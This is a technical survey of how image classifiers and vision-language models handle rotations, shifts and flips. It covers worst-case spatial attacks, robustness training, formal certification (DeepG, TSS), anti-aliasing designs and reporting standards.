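The standard networks were trained on few rotated images, which might be enough to explain their failures. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training on randomly rotated and shifted copies. They also tried worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

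| Grid accuracy after training on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| Random copies, same range as the test | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Random copies, wider range (40°, 13%) | 96.95% | 61.69% | 33.86% |
| Worst of 10, same range as the test | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst of 10, wider range | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |

Training on randomly transformed copies nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped greatly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised random accuracy from 63.39% to 68.60%, but grid accuracy rose by less than 3 points and accuracy on untransformed images fell from 75.96% to 65.96%. Random accuracy alone would have made the training look successful, although an attacker could still fool the network on two thirds of the images. Worst-of-10 training worked much better, with almost no loss of accuracy on untransformed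 images, but took about six times as long as ordinary training.

Ordinary ImageNet training already includes some practice with shifts, because it uses random crops. Without the crops, grid accuracy fell from 31.42% to 16.52%.

They also tried voting, which requires no new training. The program makes several copies of the input, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the network's most frequent answer. Combined with worst-of-10 training, voting raised the best grid accuracy to 98.47% on MNIST, 81.52% on CIFAR-10 and 56.45% on ImageNet. It did little for a network that couldn't classify the copies correctly. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, it raised grid accuracy only to 7.85% and cut accuracy on untransformed images from 92.62% to 80.37%.

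Another row gives results for networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, which can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Their grid accuracy was 1.20% on MNIST, against 26.02% for the standard network, and 6.02% on CIFAR-10, against 2.80%. This training made networks much more fragile to rotations and shifts on MNIST and slightly less fragile on CIFAR-10. It did not give useful protection on either dataset.

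### Proving that no transformation changes the answer

The angles in the grid are 2 degrees apart, and the ImageNet shifts are 12 pixels apart, so a model can classify all 775 versions of an image correctly and still misclassify one that falls between them. Grid accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy over the full continuous range.

Certification gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. For each image, a program tries to prove that no transformation in the range changes the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the program proves safe. An image may still be safe if the proof fails, because the method may be too crude to show it.

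The simplest proofs use intervals. The program computes each pixel's minimum and maximum brightness over the whole range of angles, then checks whether any image within those limits could get a different label. This treats the pixels as independent, although a single angle determines all of them. The limits therefore include many images that no rotation could produce, and these images often make the proof fail.

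Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed limits with sloping lines that follow the angle. In their example, one pixel's brightness falls from 0.98 to 0.44 as the image turns from 0.1 to 0.7 radians (about 6 to 40 degrees). Their program, DeepG, finds the lower line in three steps:

1. It samples five angles $\phi$ and fits a line that is no higher than the pixel's brightness at any of them, $1.07 - 0.90\phi$.
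2. The brightness could still dip below the line between the samples. But it can change only so fast as the image turns, and from that limit DeepG calculates that the dip is at most 0.10.
3. It lowers the line by that amount, to $0.97 - 0.90\phi$, which is a valid lower limit at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

DeepG finds an upper line in the same way. A second program, the verifier, carries the lines for all the pixels through the network's layers. It computes the lowest score the correct label could receive and the highest score each other label could receive. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, the network predicts the correct label throughout the range.

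The table shows results for networks trained on transformed and adversarially perturbed images. The percentages are of the images that the network classified correctly before any transformation. The first column of results gives the share of these images that the network misclassified under at least one of 100 random transformations.

| Family | Broken by random search | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
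|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotations up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotations up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |

The search and the proof together leave 1.4% of CIFAR-10 images undecided, meaning neither broken nor certified, compared with 22% for MNIST shifts.

These figures also depend on the denominator. The CIFAR-10 network classified 71.2% of the untransformed images correctly, and 87.8% of those is 62.5% of all the images. The later *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) counts all the images, so it lists DeepG at 62.5% for the same rotations.

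DeepG was slow, and recent work has mostly made this kind of proof faster. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaced its step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4. Both versions certified 98% of the 100 test images, which were all the images the network classified correctly. With the same network and rotations, they certified only 86% when they split the range into 6-degree pieces instead of 1-degree pieces.

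The choice of proof method can affect certified accuracy even more. For one CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certified 65% of the images, while a rival method designed for speed certified at most 23%. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a weak proof as much as a weak network. Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their method certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network not specially trained for rotations.

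### Certifying a smoothed classifier

Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), developed by Li and colleagues, changes the classifier to make its robustness easier to prove. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most likely label. If that label is much more likely than any other, a small change to the input can't alter the prediction.

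For shifts, the random alterations are themselves shifts. Two shifts in a row equal a single shift, as long as the program fills the gaps by reflection. Shifting the input therefore only moves the range of copies that the classifier considers, and the winning label's margin determines how far the input can move before another label might win. Whole-pixel shifts are also finite in number, so an evaluator can try them all.

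Rotations are harder, because rotating by 15 degrees twice doesn't give quite the same pixels as rotating by 30 degrees once. TSS instead adds random noise to the pixels and checks the smoothed classifier at many closely spaced angles $\alpha_i$. It certifies the whole range if the correct label wins at every sampled angle and

$$M < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\min_i\left[\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A^{(i)}\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(p_B^{(i)}\big)\right].$$

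Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A^{(i)}$ is a lower limit on the winning label's probability at angle $\alpha_i$, and $p_B^{(i)}$ is an upper limit on the runner-up's. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. $M$ is an upper limit on the distance, in pixel values, between any rotated image in the range and the nearest sampled one. For instance, if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the limits at the weakest angle are 90% and 10%, the right-hand side is about 0.64. If $M$ is larger than that, the program can sample more angles to reduce $M$.

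Unlike DeepG, TSS certifies a smoothed classifier rather than the original network. *Position* (2025), a critique of the security value of certificates, also describes this feature of smoothing. TSS estimates the probabilities from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%. For rotations, they also blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame. This avoids having to choose how to fill the corners, but it discards about a fifth of a square image.

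TSS works on full-sized ImageNet pictures. Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of 500 test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 63.6% for the same range and 70.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees. On ImageNet, the TSS model was no more accurate than an ordinary network under a random search for rotations that cause errors. It classified 37.8% of the images correctly, compared with 40.0% for the ordinary network. Under stronger searches, the two were nearly equal, at 37.8% and 37.0%.

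### Certificates for a moving camera

Rotating a flat picture covers only one kind of camera movement. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended the line-based proofs to a camera that turns or moves in three dimensions. The method assumes a roughly flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway. Camera movement then changes the picture by a homography, a rule that can reproduce perspective, so that the far side of a sign looks smaller than the near side.

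The tests used 100 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, 69% of the images were certified for camera rolls of up to 5 degrees, which rotate the picture in its own plane, but only 7% were certified for sideways turns of up to 5 degrees. On MNIST, the certified share for sideways turns fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10.

Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible and had not been trained for robustness. They certified 16% of its test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. They interpret these low rates as practical vulnerabilities, but some of the shortfall could also come from the proofs, since the lines still admit some images that no camera movement would produce. They certified nothing for a set of traffic-sign networks, but 178 of those attempts ran out of time.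 Finding camera positions that cause errors would show how much of the shortfall comes from the networks.

### What a report has to state

Technical standards define terms for these tests but leave most of the choices open. The German standards institute DIN (2020) lists DIN SPEC 92001-2, a specification on AI robustness, as current. It includes the term "spatial robustness", which *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes as the ability to handle geometric transformations such as translation and rotation. The specification classes this as robustness to corrupted data, not robustness to deliberate attacks. That suggests measuring it by random accuracy, but Engstrom and colleagues use the same term for tests that search for the worst case. The spatial robustness of their standard CIFAR-10 network is 61% when measured by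 random accuracy and less than 3% when measured by worst-case accuracy.

The international standards are broader still. According to Wang and colleagues, ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. A draft of ISO/IEC 25059 replaces "ability" with "degree", which implies measurement, but no test can cover "any circumstances". ISO/IEC TR 24028 is more practical for classifiers because it refers to known inputs and inputs within a certain range. The system should classify them "consistently", which Wang and colleagues take to mean correctly, although the constant classifier would also meet the literal requirement.

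The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods, the kind of proof that DeepG provides. DIN's contents list for the companion overview, TR 24029-1, includes "vibration and rotation" among its example image perturbations.

These definitions don't fix a range or a score, so the evaluator has to state both, along with the order of the operations, the filling and the interpolation. For a random score, the evaluator also has to report the distribution of the transformations, and for a worst-case score, the search method and the number of tries. For a certified score, the evaluator has to report the proof method, the time limit, whether the guarantee is certain or statistical, and whether it covers the original network or a smoothed version. All three kinds of score have to be reported with the number of images and the denominator. With 100 images, as in several of the certification experiments,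 a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

An adequate statement about the CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues would be: "The network classified 2.80% of all test images correctly in every one of 775 versions. Each version was the image rotated by one of 31 equally spaced angles of up to 30 degrees, then shifted by one of 25 offsets of up to 3 pixels in each direction, with bilinear interpolation and black filling."

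## Why small translations change a network's answer

In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, shifting images by up to 3 pixels lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93% to 66% in the worst case. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position, so they ought to recognise a cat anywhere in the frame, but most lose this property when they shrink the image internally. Vision transformers lose it when they cut the image into patches.

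### Convolution moves with the image

In one dimension, a convolutional layer with weights $w_k$ turns a row of values $x(n)$ into

$$y(n) = \sum_k w_k\, x(n+k).$$

If the row moves $s$ places to the right, $x(n)$ becomes $x(n-s)$ and $y(n)$ becomes $y(n-s)$. The outputs keep their values and move with the row, so the layer is equivariant to shifts. Operations that treat each value separately, such as the ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), are also equivariant. Many classifiers then average each feature over all positions, and the average doesn't depend on where the values are.

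Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that a network made only of these parts gives the same answer wherever a pattern appears, even if the pattern is unlike anything in the training data. The one they trained on CIFAR-10 was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate (80%) as a similar conventional network. However, every layer has to work at full resolution, which takes too much computation for large images.

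### What goes wrong when a layer skips values

To save computation, most networks repeatedly keep only every second value in each direction, which is called subsampling or using a stride of 2. For example, max-pooling with width 2 and stride 2 splits a row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each. This is the same as taking the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, and then discarding every second result.

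The signal in this table comes from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019). The shift moves every value one place to the left, and the leftmost value wraps around to the right end.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Maximum of each pair of neighbours | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
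| Every second value | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

When the signal shifts, the maximum shifts with it, as the output of a convolution would. The network's answer changes because the layer discards some values, and the shift moves values it used to keep into positions it discards. Averaging at the end doesn't fix this, because the averages before and after the shift differ by a factor of two.

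The size of the error depends on how much the row alternates from one place to the next. For a row $z(n)$ of even length $N$, numbered from 0, with mean $m$,

$$\text{mean of even places} = m + a, \qquad \text{mean of odd places} = m - a, \qquad a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (-1)^n z(n).$$

For the row of maxima, $m$ is 0.75 and $a$ is −0.25, which gives the two averages in the table. The alternating part of the row goes −0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25. A layer that keeps every second value gets the same number each time, so the alternating part looks like a constant. This is aliasing, in which sampling makes a fine pattern look like a coarser one. Zhang compares it to wheels that seem to spin backwards in films.

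By the sampling theorem, samples capture a pattern faithfully only if each cycle of the pattern contains more than two samples. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second position, so it can capture only patterns whose cycles span more than four positions. Azulay and Weiss prove that if a layer's features contain nothing finer than its stride allows, their average over the kept positions does not change when the image shifts. Sharp features break this condition. With a stride of 2, for example, a feature that responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its window will respond when the eye is at an even position and vanish when it is at an odd one.

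In the example, a shift of two places does no harm because the kept values move to places that are also kept. Each further halving doubles the smallest harmless shift. The VGG network that Zhang examined halves five times, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are harmless. Azulay and Weiss give a figure of 60 pixels for InceptionResNetV2, so they expect exact invariance for one in 3,600 possible translations.

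### How often a single pixel matters

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on six trained ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. Three of the networks changed their answer for 6% to 7% of the images. In another, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels and moved it by one pixel inside a black frame. The same three networks changed 18% to 20% of their answers, and the highest rate for any network was close to 30%. Azulay and Weiss moved every image by one pixel without searching for a harmful shift, and people can't see the difference.

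The gap between the tests seems to come from how familiar the images were. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are close-ups of the dog's face. A one-pixel shift had a near-zero chance of changing the answer for cropped images that closely resembled training images, but the chance approached 30% for the least typical ones. Training on randomly cropped images had therefore given the networks some tolerance of shifts, but mainly for the kinds of picture they had seen.

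### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang blurred the signal after taking the maximum and before subsampling. In the example, the blur replaces each value with the sum of a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original signal and 0.75 throughout for the shifted one. The outputs still differ, but much less, and both average 0.75 because the blur has removed the alternating part.

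On CIFAR-10, a standard VGG network gave the same answer for two random shifts of an image 88.1% of the time. A blur over five values raised this consistency to 96.3%, and accuracy on unshifted images also rose, from 91.6% to 93.2%. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where the same blur raised the consistency of ResNet-50, a widely used network, by 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers instead raised it by only 0.6 points.

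Regardless of the shift, blurring is only an approximate fix. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.75 from each value and applies a ReLU. The original signal becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the shifted one becomes all zeros, so their averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example, and Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, argue that even an ideal blur would not prevent this. When Azulay and Weiss ran their shrunken-image test on Zhang's ImageNet networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

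### Letting the image choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić removed the fixed grid instead. Sampling a row with stride 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions, and an image has four such choices. A shift only changes which choice produces which set of values. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), computes all of them and keeps the one with the largest sum of squares. In the example, the candidates for the original signal are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, whose squares sum to 2 and 4. The candidates for the shifted signal are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0, so APS picks 1, 1, 1, 1 both times.

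Later layers then receive the same values, possibly shifted, so a ReLU can't make them differ. APS is exact for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, in which pixels that leave one side return on the other, provided the network's convolutions also wrap round at the borders. On ImageNet, APS raised the consistency of ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 100% for cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels, and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The rare exceptions are ties, where two candidates have equal sums. This happened for 10 of the 50,000 images in one version that combined APS with blurring.

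The guarantee comes from the design, so it holds before any training and for any image. Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down and shifted them. APS remained 100% consistent, while the consistency of a network trained on shifted copies fell from 97.8% to 84.9%. But both networks labelled only about 45% of the upside-down images correctly.

### Patches and position codes

A vision transformer subsamples heavily in its first step. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting an image into patches $p$ pixels wide and computing features for each is the same as a convolution with a stride of $p$. With 16-pixel patches, a one-pixel shift to the right pushes one column of pixels out of every patch and brings another in. Only shifts by multiples of 16 pixels keep the patches intact and move them to new places on the grid.

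Even shifts by whole patches can change the output. The attention step, which mixes features from all the patches, ignores their order, so designers add position codes. An absolute code adds a different set of numbers to the features at each place on the grid, so the same patch of fur has different features in the top left corner than in the centre. A relative code depends only on the distance and direction between two patches, which stay the same when both move together. Relative codes remove this problem for shifts by whole patches, but not for smaller shifts, which change the patches' contents.

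### Cyclic and realistic shifts

When a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the frame on one side and a new strip enters on the other. To imitate this, evaluators take two overlapping crops from a larger photograph. A cyclic shift instead moves the lost strip to the opposite edge, which doesn't happen when an ordinary camera turns. It does match how a 360-degree panorama shifts, because the panorama's left and right edges show adjacent parts of the scene. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a vision-language model, for such images. Their image-text matching scores then typically stayed within a set bound under cyclic shifts, including shifts of sizes not used in fine-tuning.

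Chaman and Dokmanić's results on ordinary photographs show how much a network's consistency depends on the kind of shift. The table gives the consistency of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for shifts of up to 3 pixels. In the last column, the networks pad the borders with zeros, and each shifted image is cropped from a copy of the original with a black margin.

| Subsampling method | Cyclic shifts | Crop shifts |
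|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Blur over five values | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| APS | 100% | 95.1% |
| APS and blur | 100% | 96.3% |

With crop shifts, APS lost its perfect score and did no better than blurring. The proof applies only to images that contain the same pixels in the same circular order, and a crop shift replaces some of the pixels. In an image 224 pixels on a side, a one-pixel sideways shift replaces only 224 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.4%. But Chaman and Dokmanić explain that each layer spreads and amplifies the difference until it affects the whole image. The new pixels can also change which grid APS picks when two have nearly equal sums, and then every value passed to the next layer changes.

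### The "Lost in Translation" tests

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether large training sets or guarantees for cyclic shifts protect a model against realistic shifts. They resized ImageNet photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and moved a 224 × 224 crop around within them. They used 1,000 images in which the labelled object stays inside every possible crop.

They checked whether shifting an image changed the predicted label. They also used the model's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 images of the same class, and checked whether the shifted copy retrieved the same picture. The second test matters because many programs use such features directly, without a classifier. The table gives the share of images for which no permitted shift caused a change, which is a measure of worst-case consistency, not accuracy.

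| Model | Accuracy | Same label, 1 pixel | Same label, up to 9 pixels | Same nearest picture, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 95.1% |

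Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of images in large models such as ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network; OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion images with text; and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images. The 40% figure counts images whose nearest picture changed, which happened for 37.6% of images with DINOv2 and 43.0% with OpenCLIP. DINOv2's label changed for only 6.5%. Retrieval is a demanding test because among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally close to the query, and a slight change in the features can reorder them. Still, 6.5% is a high rate of label changes for a shift that nobody can see, especially since the object stayed in full view.

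AFC is a convolutional network whose design guarantees the same answer under every cyclic shift. The guarantee doesn't extend to realistic shifts, where moving the image by one pixel changed AFC's label for 2.7% of the images and its nearest picture for 10.2%. AFC was still steadier than any other unmodified model in the table. Removing aliasing therefore helps with realistic shifts, although it can't deal with the new content at the border.

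The last row shows Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, which needs no retraining. A simple formula scores every 140 × 140 crop of the input, and only the crop with the highest score goes to the model. If the image shifts by a pixel, the same crop usually still wins, and the model then receives exactly the same pixels. They prove a lower limit on how often this happens. Along each side of a 224-pixel image there are 85 positions for the crop. One-pixel shifts in either direction extend these to 87, of which 83 are available in every shifted version. If the highest score is equally likely to be anywhere, it falls within the shared area with probability

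$$\left(\frac{83}{87}\right)^2 \approx 91\%.$$

So this fix is approximate for realistic shifts, and its guarantee weakens as the shifts grow. For shifts of up to 9 pixels the limit is 42%, although the label actually stayed the same for 89.5% of the images. If the crops can wrap round the edges, the method is exact for cyclic shifts by whole pixels, and DINOv2 keeps an accuracy of 83.9%.

### Newer transformers and vision-language models

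Objects in front of a real camera rarely move by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli and Soudry designed a vision transformer that also handles shifts by a fraction of a pixel. They replaced the patch step with several small convolutions, each with a blur before subsampling, and removed the positional encodings. They also replaced ordinary attention, which compares every patch with every other, with a version that compares features using sums over all positions, because a cyclic shift doesn't change those sums.

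On ImageNet, Michaeli and Soudry's model kept its label for 99.5% of images after a random cyclic shift by whole pixels and 99.4% after one that included half-pixels. The transformer they started from scored 91.4% and 89.8%. A version with APS scored 100% and 94.0%, so its guarantee did not extend to half-pixels. The new model's invariance is not quite exact because it keeps a standard activation function; an alternative that would have made it exact lowered performance too much. Accuracy was 81.8%, against 82.0% for the original. They also found the new model considerably more robust to realistic shifts than similar models, though it requires more computation.

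Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, tried to predict each patch's place in an image from its features alone, using DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and microscope images that look much the same everywhere. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average position, predictions scored 0.86 with features from a small DINOv2 model and 0.97 with features from DINOv3. DINOv3 uses relative position codes, so such codes don't guarantee that features are free of position information. In a separate experiment, a single attention layer with the same type of code learned to output each patch's coordinates from random input.

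Pawlowsky and colleagues then replaced the codes with ALiBi, which reduces the attention between two patches in proportion to their distance. They measured distance as if the image wrapped round, and fine-tuned the models to reproduce the original features. The score fell to −0.06 for DINOv2. They also cyclically shifted images in a segmentation task, in which the model labels each part of a picture. The ALiBi version's segmentation score stayed at 0.769, while ordinary DINOv2's fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, apparently because the program that read its features had enough labelled examples to learn to ignore position. ALiBi made a larger difference on microscope images with very few labels, raising the score from 0.29 to 0.57. It does not solve the one-pixel problem, because the model still cuts the image into the same patches.

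Vision-language models are also sensitive to shifts. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions about images and shifted each image cyclically by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels left or right.

| Model | Answers that changed | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.7% | 22.9% |
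| Gemma-3-12B | 14.5% | 35.5% |

The larger Gemma model answered more of the original questions correctly than the smaller one (53% against 47%), but changed its answers more often. Some questions are about where things are, so a shift could occasionally change the correct answer, but Wani and colleagues found similar rates of change when they blurred or compressed images, which doesn't move anything in them.

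In one run with Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones, out of 27,944. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of these changes.

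## Rotations and reflections

A rotation moves pixels more the further they are from the centre, whereas a shift moves every pixel by the same distance. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 1-degree rotation moves the pixel halfway up one side by about 2 pixels, and a 30-degree rotation moves it by 58. Rotation also changes the direction of every edge. A horizontal reflection keeps the picture upright and swaps left and right. The architecture of an ordinary convolutional network doesn't make its features equivariant to rotation or reflection.

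### Where the pixels go

If $x$ counts pixels to the right of the image's centre and $y$ counts pixels above it, an anticlockwise rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves the point $(x, y)$ to $(x', y')$, where

$$x' = x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

At 90 degrees the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so a pixel 10 places to the right of the centre and 4 above it moves to $(-4, 10)$, where another pixel used to be. Quarter-turns of a square image therefore only rearrange its pixels, and so do mirror flips of any image. In an image $W$ pixels wide, a horizontal flip moves column $w$ (counting from 0) to column $W - 1 - w$.

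At 30 degrees the same pixel lands between pixel centres:

$$x' = 10(0.866) - 4(0.5) = 6.66, \qquad y' = 10(0.5) + 4(0.866) = 8.46.$$

If the program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels, a single white pixel at $(10, 4)$ on a black background becomes four grey pixels, with 40%, 31%, 18% and 14% of the original brightness. A test at 30 degrees therefore combines the rotation with a slight blur and filled corners, and any of the three could cause an error.

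Rotating a photograph by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees blurs it and leaves empty corners. For this reason, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, rotated photographs only by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Cropping removes the empty corners but not the blur, and a square crop that avoids the corners at every angle keeps only half the picture's area.

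### Why filters respond differently to a turned edge

Consider a filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Its output is the total brightness of the right column minus that of the left. With black as 0 and white as 1, it gives these results:

| Patch under the filter | Output | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, dark on the left | 3 | 3 |
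| Diagonal edge, dark at the upper left | 2 | 2 |
| Horizontal edge, dark at the top | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, dark on the right (the mirror image) | −3 | 0 |

Translating an image only moves a filter's output, but rotating it changes the output's value, and a quarter-turn or mirror flip can reduce that value to zero. Rotating the filter with the image would restore the match, which is the idea behind rotation-equivariant networks. An ordinary network has to learn a separate filter for each direction, and its later layers have to learn separate combinations of those filters. Training on upright photographs does little to teach it the combinations needed to recognize an upside-down dog.

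Rotation also affects the features produced by large vision encoders (the parts of vision-language models that turn images into features). Qiu and colleagues compared the features of written characters with those of rotated copies, using CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (an encoder trained on images and text) and the encoder of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The features stayed similar up to about 30 degrees, then became less similar as the angle increased, with the steepest drop for DINOv2.

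### Horizontal and vertical flips

Many developers flip training images horizontally at random, because this doubles the number of images without requiring new photographs, and the results usually look like ordinary photographs. If an object is mirror-symmetric, its reflection also matches the view a camera would capture from another position.

A vertical flip equals a horizontal flip followed by a half-turn, so it puts the sky at the bottom and a dog on its back. Gravity makes such pictures rare, so training on them puts effort into images that the model will rarely be given. But the microscope images that Pawlowsky and colleagues used have no preferred direction, so flipping one vertically produces another plausible image.

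Even horizontal flips change the distribution of photographs slightly. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured this change in *Visual Chirality*. In geometry, an object is chiral if no rotation or shift can line it up with its mirror image. Lin and colleagues call a distribution of images visually chiral to the extent that pictures and their reflections differ in probability. Neither property implies the other. A hand is geometrically chiral, but left and right hands are about equally common in photographs, so reflection barely changes the distribution of hand pictures. Photographs of a symmetric object are visually chiral if photographers always view it from one side.

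They trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, to tell photographs from their mirror images, using about 700,000 Instagram pictures of people. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training images | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Resized to a fixed size | 92% | 57% |
| Cropped at random | 80% | 59% |
| Cropped at random, no text | 74% | 55% |

The 92% accuracy was partly an artefact of JPEG compression. Heatmaps of the regions that most influenced the network's answers often highlighted areas near the corners of the picture, where compression had left traces. Random cropping removed the most obvious of these. Text was the strongest remaining cue, since mirrored writing is easy to recognise. Without text, the network relied on watches (usually worn on the left wrist), the buttoned side of shirt collars, shirt pockets and the way people hold phones to a mirror.

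The network scored 81% on one dataset of faces and 60% on another that it had not trained on. In a sample of the first, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and more than two thirds looked slightly to the left. The lower scores on unfamiliar datasets suggest that some cues are specific to particular datasets. But the Flickr scores come from networks trained only on pictures of people, so they don't show how well a network trained on Flickr's landscapes and close-ups would do.

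The traces of image processing are less obvious. Most camera sensors record one colour at each pixel, in a fixed pattern, and software estimates the other two, a step called demosaicing. JPEG then compresses the picture in small blocks. If $T$ is the flip and $J$ the processing, $J(T(x))$ and $T(J(x))$ can differ, so processing can leave a mark that people can't see but that shows whether someone flipped the image afterwards. Lin and colleagues found that random cropping removes this asymmetry when either step is used alone, but not when the two are combined. They confirmed this by training networks on processed images of pure noise, which contain no collars or watches.

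### How vision-language models tell left from right

Flipping an image horizontally leaves the answer to "What animal is this?" unchanged but reverses the answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, investigated which part of a model's input determines its answers about left and right. They left every pixel in place and mirrored only the position codes, so that a patch in column $w$ of a grid $W$ patches wide received the code for column $W - 1 - w$.

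On questions that the models answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image, this edit alone produced the flipped-image answer 84.3% to 93.2% of the time across Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B. These models therefore seem to tell left from right mainly by the position codes in the vision encoder, and much less by the direction the contents of each patch face.

Because there are only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes a model's answer also counts as a success. Cui and colleagues checked for this by randomly shuffling the columns' codes. The share of answers reversed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when the shuffle happened to swap the order of the two objects than when it kept the order. But many answers changed even when the order stayed the same, so the effect is due partly to direction and partly to disruption.

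### Naming, measuring and predicting

Tests of rotation often conflate three abilities: naming the object in a rotated image, saying how far the image has been rotated, and predicting what an image would show after a rotation without seeing the result. The usual robustness tests measure the first.

A model can't be fully invariant and also measure the rotation. Suppose its features satisfy $f(R_\theta x) = f(x)$ for every rotation $R_\theta$. Whatever function $g$ later layers apply to those features,

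$$g(f(R_\theta x)) = g(f(x)),$$

so the model gives the same answer for all angles. If a test shows each image at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, that answer is right once in four. Predicting fails for a similar reason. A half-turn changes "81" into "18", so invariant features would be identical for the two, although one should produce the answer "18" and the other "81". Equivariant features avoid the conflict because they preserve the angle, and later layers can still discard it when the task is to name the object.

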